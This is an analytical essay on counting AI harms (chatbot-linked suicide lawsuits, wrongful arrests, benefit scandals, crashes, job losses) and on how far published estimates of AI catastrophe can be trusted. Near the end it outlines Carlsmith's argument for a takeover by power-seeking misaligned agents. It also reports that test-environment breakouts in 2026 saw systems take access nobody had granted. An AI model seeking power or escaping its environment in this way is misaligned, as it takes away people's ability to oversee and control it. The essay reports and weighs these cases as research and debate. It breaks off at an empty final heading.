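*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of the first of these cases to reach a court. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after growing attached to a character on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personalities. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss her suit and kept the company's two founders in the case. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, according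 to the Associated Press (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the agreement included the founders. The settlement leaves open whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which is ongoing, his parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. Their case is now coordinated with others before San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman. The lawyers who requested the coordination described eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

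The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If it is a product, the families can use product liability law, under which a maker may have to pay for a defect even if it took reasonable care.

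The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Some people are suing over harm they survived. Lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that months of talking to ChatGPT left two of them with psychosis, from which they are recovering. One event can also produce many suits. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the families of seven victims sued OpenAI for failing to alert the police to the alleged shooter. Another thirty people who had been present sued in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

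Other suits describe different ways a chatbot might contribute to a death. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed a plan for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A federal judge has let a case over two deaths continue alongside the state proceedings (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

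State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. A state could probably win on that point without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The attorneys general also complain about AI agents that commit computer crimes, a worry more often associated with AI safety researchers.

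### Users who show signs of suicidal planning

OpenAI has published the only figures that cover ChatGPT's users as a whole. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

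These are signs of distress, which people may have had before they opened the chatbot. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at the world average rate, about 1,400 would do so each week. Nearly all of the 1.2 million therefore survive the week in which OpenAI's software flags them.

The 1.2 million figure may also be quite inaccurate. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the software wrongly flagged one in every thousand users, that would be 800,000 people, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million. The software will also miss people who hide what they intend. OpenAI says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

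OpenAI reported that an update to its chatbot had cut unsatisfactory responses in conversations about self-harm by an estimated 65%. The company judged the responses by its own standards, and the clinicians who helped with the evaluation agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The estimate does not measure what happened to users afterwards.

### Arrests, benefits and medical cover

The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that US police had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after facial-recognition matches. Robert Williams, whose case was the first to become public, spent about thirty hours in custody in Detroit in 2020 over a watch theft he had nothing to do with. The true number is certainly higher than eight, because police do not always disclose that they used the software, and a defendant who accepts a plea bargain may never find out.

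Automated decisions about public benefits have affected far more people. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the government unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people, according to the country's Federal Court. Officials used a computer to spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, and treated any mismatch with the person's fortnightly reports as an overpayment. This was simple arithmetic, so Robodebt counts as an AI harm only under a broad definition of AI. The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal is a clearer case of AI harm. Tax officials there wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and Amnesty International showed in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they had used a self-learning risk model that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign.

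Medical cover is harder to assess because insurers refuse some claims correctly. A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the insurer was automating its reviews. The rise is suspicious, but we can't tell from it how many refusals were wrong or how many would have happened without automation. Patients' families are suing the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth, over a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care. They allege that about nine in ten refusals are reversed when patients appeal. Few patients appeal, though, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average. UnitedHealth denies that the program decides who gets cover.

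### Cars, weapons and jobs

In April 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), closed an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. The investigation covered only Tesla crashes up to August 2023, and the records were incomplete because Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or similar device had gone off. NHTSA estimated that these made up about 18% of crashes reported to police.

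The largest death tolls attributed to AI come from war, where the evidence is hardest to check. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said it was wrong about one time in ten and that they sometimes spent only twenty seconds checking a target. If they were right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, but nobody has published how many of them died as a result. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists.

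Branko Marcetic, writing in Jacobin, also blames AI for the deaths of scores of Iranian schoolgirls in a US strike in 2026. He cites a Bloomberg report that military staff fed intelligence into Maven, a targeting tool made by Palantir, and did hours of work in minutes because they assumed it would highlight any errors. He calls AI "directly responsible" for mass deaths in war, but his account of the school strike suggests that the fault was partly human, since officers relied on the tool for a check it did not perform.

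The usual count of jobs lost to AI relies on the reasons employers give for cuts. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, US employers attributed 54,836 of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI, about 4.5% of the total. Employers have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role. Adopting AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people, but a company that fears bad publicity may not mention AI. The count also includes some announced cuts that never happen and leaves out people firms would have hired without AI.

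In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford used records from a large payroll company to track the employment of young workers. Since generative AI spread, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. The researchers accounted for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, which makes AI a more plausible cause. Other changes could still have affected young workers in exposed jobs, such as programming, more than those in less exposed jobs, such as nursing.

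| Harm | Count | Source | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths linked to chatbots | Roughly 40 worldwide since 2023 | News reports and court filings | Deaths after which nobody read the chat logs; it also includes some in which the chatbot may have made no difference |
| Coordinated lawsuits over ChatGPT | 33 by December 2026 | The San Francisco Focal | Families who did not sue or who sued elsewhere; some of the 33 involve no death |
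| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% a week, about 1.2 million people | OpenAI, October 2025 | What happened to them, and whether ChatGPT helped or hurt |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition | At least 8 in the US by January 2025 | The Washington Post | Arrests in which police did not disclose the software |
| Unlawful automated benefit debts | About 433,000 people in Australia | Federal Court of Australia | Illness and hardship that followed; the system was not AI in the narrow sense |
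| Refusals of care after a hospital stay | 22.7% of requests to UnitedHealthcare in 2022 | US Senate subcommittee | How many refusals were wrong, and how many were due to software |
| Fatal crashes with driver assistance | At least 13 involving Tesla's Autopilot, to August 2023 | NHTSA | Other manufacturers, later crashes, and crashes the system prevented |
| People marked as military targets | Up to 37,000 in Gaza | +972 Magazine | How many were civilians, and how many died because of the marking |
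| Job cuts that employers attribute to AI | 54,836 in the US in 2025 | Challenger, Gray & Christmas | People never hired, and freelancers who lost work |

### What incident databases record

Two public databases try to cover every kind of harm. Editors of the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accept any event in which people allege that an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Most entries start from news stories, and the editors group all the stories about one event under a single number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the other, a monitor that relies more on automation. Its software scans news from around the world, picks out articles about AI incidents and groups them.

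The OECD separates incidents, in which someone came to harm, from hazards, in which someone plausibly could have. Marcetic describes a case that would be a hazard. According to CNN, a US military analyst used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to write a report on a Chinese ship, and the report wrongly described nuclear weapons components on board. Aircraft had already taken off to support a boarding when officials discovered the mistake.

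Stanford's AI Index, an annual review that uses the AI Incident Database, reported 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The count depends on press coverage as well as the amount of harm, so the increase doesn't show that AI became 56% more harmful. If journalists cover one in fifty harmful events one year and one in twenty-five the next, the count doubles even if the number of events stays the same. Reporting on chatbots very likely increased. After the first lawsuits, more bereaved parents knew to look through a child's chat history, and more lawyers were willing to take the case.

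The number of users has also grown, with ChatGPT going from about 100 million a week in November 2023 to 800 million two years later. With eight times as many users, a product could become much safer for each of them and still injure more people in total. A regulator deciding how urgent the problem is would want the total, but a parent deciding whether to let a child use the product would care more about the injury rate per user.

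The databases also undercount harms that don't make the news. News outlets report it when a chatbot tells a teenager something terrible, but usually not when a program wrongly rejects tenants. The entries are most useful as a list of ways AI can go wrong. To measure a trend, researchers need records kept whether or not a case is newsworthy, such as coroners' findings, court files and crash reports.

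### Did the chatbot cause the death?

About nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year worldwide, according to the World Health Organization. Suppose a billion people use chatbots, and suppose that chatbots have no effect on suicide at all. The expected number of suicides among users is then

1,000,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 90,000 a year.

The true figure would differ somewhat, since chatbot users are not a random sample of humanity and suicide rates vary with age, sex and country, but there would still be tens of thousands of such deaths. Many of these people would have used a chatbot in their last weeks, and some would have told it how they felt. We would therefore expect to find a long list of users who died by suicide even if chatbots were harmless.

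We would also expect this if chatbots were dangerous. If they raised the suicide rate among their users by 1%, about 900 more people would die each year, many times the number of deaths in all the lawsuits. A 1% reduction would prevent about as many deaths. Suicide rates change by more than that from year to year for other reasons, so either effect could easily go unnoticed in national statistics.

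A simple comparison of users with non-users would not show whether conversations with chatbots cause deaths. People may turn to a chatbot because they are lonely or desperate, in which case heavy users would die more often even if the conversations did them no harm.

A court has to decide about one person instead of a population, and both sides in these cases have offered evidence that is relevant but incomplete. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that in the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described years of suicidal thoughts from before he used it. Such a history makes it more likely that he would have died anyway, but the chatbot could still have contributed to the death of someone already at risk. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's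 conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and there can be several such factors.

Tech Justice Law, which represents the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, says that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. If the lawyers are right about his history, the case against the chatbot is stronger than in most of these deaths. However, some people hide their distress from everyone around them, and the chat logs from his last months can't establish what he would have done without ChatGPT.

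Researchers can get closer to an answer for a whole population, and the best method is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which version of a chatbot each person gets. It would be wrong to give anyone a version believed to be more dangerous, but a company could compare its current model with one that has extra safeguards. Because deaths are rare, researchers would need to follow about 17 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in a death rate of nine per 100,000. Only the largest companies have that many users, and they would need access to death records. A smaller trial could measure suicidal thoughts with a standard questionnaire, which would show sooner whether a design was helping, but not whether it prevented deaths.

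Companies also release new models in stages and withdraw old ones. If a model reached some regions a few months before others for reasons unrelated to mental health, researchers could check whether suicides or emergency admissions changed in the same order. They could also compare the chat histories of people who died with those of living users of the same age and sex with similar medical histories. This might show which kinds of response are most common before a death, but it would be weaker evidence than a trial because two people with the same diagnosis can be at very different risk.

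The other harms in the table raise the same question to different degrees. Investigators can often trace how a software match led to a wrongful arrest, but when a worker loses a job, even the employer may not know whether it would have kept the worker if AI did not exist.

### Harms that do not convert into deaths

Adding up the harm from AI would require a common unit, and deaths are the obvious candidate. Health economists convert illness into years of life by giving each condition a weight, so that a year with severe depression counts as some fraction of a year lost. They have no weight for a night in a cell, a refused tenancy or a faked sexual image. Someone could invent these weights, but the total would depend mostly on the weights they chose.

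Converting the harms to money doesn't work much better. US transport officials value preventing one expected death at about $13.7 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Suppose each of the 54,836 people in the layoff count lost $50,000 in wages. Their combined loss would be about $2.7 billion, the value the officials' figure gives to preventing 200 deaths. Hardly anyone would accept that the two losses are equally bad. Officials derive the $13.7 million from what people will pay to avoid small risks to their own lives, and never meant it to show how many lost salaries are as bad as a death. The method also counts a banker's dismissal as worse than a cleaner's, because the banker loses more pay.

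Discrimination is even harder to measure, because it may not change the total. If a hiring program rejects a qualified Black applicant and picks an equally qualified white one, the same number of people have jobs as before. The wrong is in how the program treated the first applicant, which won't show up in a sum of everyone's income.

Some of these harms lead to deaths that don't appear in any count of AI deaths. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs during the 1970s and 1980s had death rates 50% to 100% higher than expected in the year after the layoff. People can also die because they were refused medical cover, and their death certificates will list the disease as the cause.

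### Lives saved

All of these are gross figures. To find out whether AI causes more deaths than it prevents, one would also have to count the people who are alive because of it. They are even harder to identify than the victims because, for example, a driver whose car automatically brakes in time to avoid a crash files no report.

Driverless cars provide some of the better evidence. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, studied the first 56.7 million miles its cars drove without a human driver. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than estimated for human drivers in the same cities. This is a different technology from Autopilot, which leaves a human in charge. Americans drive about 100 million miles for every road death, so 56.7 million miles are too few to compare deaths alone. About 40,000 people die on US roads each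 year, so a technology that prevented a twentieth of those deaths would save 2,000 lives a year.

Adams and colleagues (2022) studied software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Among patients whom the software flagged before treatment had begun, deaths were about 19% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not randomize how quickly clinicians responded. Wards that answer alerts quickly may also give better care in other ways, so some of the benefit may not be due to the software.

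Chatbots may also have prevented some suicides. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 of them (3%) said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These self-reports can't establish that Replika saved lives, because the survey had no comparison group and some of the students might have recovered anyway. Chat logs likewise can't establish that a chatbot caused a death.

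## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and can the estimates be trusted?

Published estimates run from effectively zero to 99.99%. People in the field call such a number p(doom), for "probability of doom", but they define doom differently. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates also cover different time periods, and some apply only if companies first build a certain kind of AI, so two people who give 2% and 20% may not disagree.

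### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The most quoted survey is from October 2023. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, answered at least one question. One question, which set no deadline, asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

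Small changes in the question affected the result. When another version asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%, even though this is only one way AI could cause the outcome and so can't be more likely than the outcome as a whole. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 38% figure comes from a question in which respondents had to assume AI could outperform humans at every task, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

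These answers are now three years old. When the respondents gave them, ChatGPT had been public for less than a year.

### The 3% who named extinction as their top worry

A survey covered in a Nature article of 21 April 2026 seemed to contradict all this. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and it reported the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). About 7.6% started the survey, and the final sample of 4,260 was about 4.3% of those invited. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered in their own words. The team sorted the answers by topic. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3%.

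Six days after the Nature article, a website misreported the finding in the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*. The question allowed each researcher only one worry, so someone who was very worried about extinction but slightly more worried about misinformation would not be in the 3%.

The 3% is the share of researchers who named extinction as their greatest worry, not their estimate of its probability. If all 3,718 had put the chance of extinction at 10% but worried most about something already happening, the survey would have found that 0% named extinction. If 3% had been certain of extinction and the rest had thought it impossible, it would have found 3%. The answers are therefore compatible with the 5% median from 2023, and with almost any other median.

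The results also depend on how the answers were categorised. O'Donovan and colleagues counted "alignment and control", at 4%, separately from extinction, and an answer about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen could have been counted as malicious use. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Even if every answer about control were really about extinction, the two topics together would total only about 7%. The survey is good evidence that in 2024 most AI researchers were thinking mainly about other things.

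It is weaker evidence that they were content with the direction of AI. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on another survey, in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asks more precise questions of people it has chosen in advance. Some are experts, and others are superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars over the next year or two. For its 2022 tournament, it defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 6% chance of human extinction. For extinction caused by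 AI, the median was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other and mostly failed.

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel about a catastrophe of the same size, about 800 million deaths at today's population, caused directly by AI. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also gives estimates for two scenarios. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the experts' median is 2% by 2100. If it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median is 10%. Experts (62%) and superforecasters (70%) thought a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, was more likely than not by 2050, but the public (35%) did not.

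AI systems now make these forecasts too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the median forecast of four leading models on 10 September was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, somewhat higher than the human experts' forecasts. For 2050, the models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Another paper, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Nine in ten of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the human answers. But the models learned from much of the same text, in which people often give 10% as the answer, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent forecasters would be.

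A fourth group of estimates looks alarming mainly because the threshold for catastrophe is low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, would meet the financial threshold. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented one result as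 a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm that could kill millions, but an expert could have been thinking mostly of financial losses. The experts thought only 5 of the 24 risks would stay above 10% if governments and companies took practical precautions.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers (Grace) | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
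| Experts in a tournament (Forecasting Research Institute) | June to October 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% |
| Standing panel of experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | May to June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Four AI models (Forecasting Research Institute) | September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
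| 272 experts (Noetel) | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy, within five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

### Individual estimates

Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, far above the panels' estimates. The median expert on the standing panel gives a 2% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's probability is more than five times as high, for a much worse event and in less than half the time.

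Other well-known figures are hard to compare with his. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Yoshua Bengio said 20% in 2023, but for things turning out "catastrophic". Dario Amodei has given a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The Forecasting Research Institute restated Amodei's estimate as a 25% chance of human extinction when it introduced its AI forecasts, which is a stronger claim than the one he made.

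The same thing happened with an estimate by Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at 46%. In the 2023 post that this number comes from, Christiano gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only a 20% chance that most people would die in that time. In September 2026, he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), which doesn't give a number for that risk.

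Three sources give the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe as 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%. Those figures leave a chance of survival of one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in ten thousand, respectively. At the other end, Yann LeCun calls an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and some lists record his estimate as zero.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". On *Newsnight*, he called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026) cites this remark in *The problem with P(doom)* and agrees with it.

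### The case against using the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that estimates of the chance of extinction by AI have no sound basis. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count, and no similar class of events seems close enough to use instead. Researchers also have no agreed theory of how AI leads to extinction, whereas astronomers can use the laws of motion to calculate an asteroid's path. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think amounts to feelings expressed as numbers. They argue that a government should not heavily restrict people on the basis of judgements those people could reasonably reject.

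The results above support much of this. A question about one cause of extinction got a higher median than a question about extinction from AI in general, so many respondents can't have had a settled belief for the survey to record. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in 2023 and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking AI researchers for a forecast treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. Someone who trains image classifiers may know little about how armies, hospitals and power grids would cope with an attack.

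The estimates depend at least as much on who answers. People who chose to attend a public event at Harvard on existential risk gave a median of about 50% on nearly the same question to which researchers had given 5%. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of effective altruists, whose movement has long funded work on existential risk. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Four years later, after rapid progress in AI, the standing panel gives 5% for an event of the same size. The institute recruited the two groups differently, which seems a likelier explanation for the lower figure than a general decline in concern.

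AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers one version of this objection to the 2023 survey. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few could have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Even if everyone who quit had been among the least worried, the median would still be 5%. This is convincing for people who quit partway, but it doesn't apply to the 85% who never started.

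Readers also introduce errors when they repeat the estimates. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, rightly objects that Hubinger's percentage makes a guess look scientific, but restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half.

### A disputed premise

Some high estimates do come from an explicit argument. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the case for a takeover by 2070 into six steps, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. It becomes possible to build powerful AI agents that make and carry out plans (65%). People have strong incentives to build them (80%). Agents that share human aims are much harder to build than agents that only seem to (40%). Some of the misaligned ones seek power over people on a large scale (65%). They end up disempowering all of humanity (40%), and this is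 an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplied together,

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues against the idea behind the third and fourth steps. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some things, such as money, computing power and not being switched off, are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will pursue them. Thorstad accepts that these things are useful but denies that agents will therefore pursue them whatever else is at stake. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for a takeover needs the still stronger claim that a wide range of agents would seek power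 to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

Mathematicians have tried to prove a similar claim. Alex Turner and his colleagues published the best-known theorems in 2021. They modelled an agent moving between states of the world and showed that, in a certain sense, the agent would do better to keep its options open under most of the goals it could have. Being switched off would remove nearly all of those options. Thorstad replies that these theorems also don't establish the catastrophic claim, because an agent could prefer to keep its options open and still care enough about other things not to overthrow humanity to do so.

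He is less persuasive when he turns to current systems. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a direct question is weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. In the breakouts from test environments in the summer of 2026, systems took access that nobody had given them, which bears on Carlsmith's fourth step. This lends some support to the ordinary claim that agents pursue things useful for their goals, but it doesn't establish the catastrophic claim that they would seek to rule the world.

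If Thorstad persuaded someone to cut the fourth probability from 65% to 6.5%, Carlsmith's total would also fall tenfold, to about 0.5%. Many experts may never have considered this contested judgement. In a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the catastrophic claim. This removes one reason for a high estimate, but it doesn't make other routes to disaster, such as a deliberate attack with an engineered pathogen, any less likely.

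### Is AI too limited to be dangerous?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi doubted that a catastrophe was near because no system in sixty years had kept improving itself without human direction. He described existing models as "narrow, statistically trained artefacts". He also argued that research was yielding less and less, since spending had risen sharply while yearly gains on a standard test of knowledge had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

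The last argument was weak even at the time. Scores on the test can't exceed 100%, and the best models were near 90%, so the gains had to shrink. The word "narrow" has become even harder to defend in the year since, because by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

His remark about self-improvement is harder to dismiss, because a system can prove theorems without being able to design its successor unaided. The International AI Safety Report, published early in 2026, similarly judged that the systems available then could not cause humanity to lose control. But Hubinger's estimate concerns later models, and the past year gives little reason to trust predictions that they will lack an ability because present ones do.

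### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Forecasters' past accuracy is one test of whether their numbers are more than feelings. On AI progress their record has been poor, and most have expected too little. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions against what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. By Todd's account, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early. Todd also underestimated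 progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. He expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

People who have underestimated the speed of AI progress should give more weight to a rapid future, and that should raise their estimates of the danger. The standing panel's experts think a catastrophe is about five times as likely by 2100 if progress is rapid as if it is slow. But their answers also imply that the increase would be limited. Someone who was certain of rapid progress and otherwise agreed with the median expert would raise their estimate from 5% to 10% for a catastrophe by 2100, and from 0.3% to 1% for one by 2030. This calculation is rough, since medians for different questions needn't fit together exactly, but the result is far below Hubinger's figure. Reaching that figure requires believing that the experts are wrong about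 how dangerous very capable AI would be, and errors about test scores are little help in deciding whether they are.

Todd's review also covers forecasts of AI's economic effects. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. Although they misjudged what AI could do, they correctly expected it to be slow to change the world outside the laboratory. A sceptic can fairly say that a catastrophe would also have to happen outside the laboratory. However, much of the economic delay comes from companies and offices that are slow to adopt new tools, and a terrorist or a runaway system would not have to wait for them.

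No one can check forecasts of extinction directly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, tests forecasters by having them name a measurable event and a deadline, then waiting. Tim Harford observes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of everyone. Each year without extinction also provides little evidence. If the risk is 10% over a decade, spread evenly, humanity has about a 99% chance of surviving the first year, compared with 100% if the risk is zero. A year of survival is therefore almost equally likely under both estimates, and it would take decades of survival to tell them apart.

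Harford sees some promise in asking about smaller losses, because people can observe them and they may help in estimating larger ones. If a forecaster expects a fatal AI accident by 2031, we will know by then whether the forecast was right. The panel thinks failures in power grids and hospitals are among the most likely sources of such harm, but it is less clear that predicting them correctly would make someone a good judge of extinction risk. The same doubt applies to AI systems that make forecasts. They now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still have to find out how the systems' accuracy declines as questions become more unusual.

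### Deciding without a reliable probability

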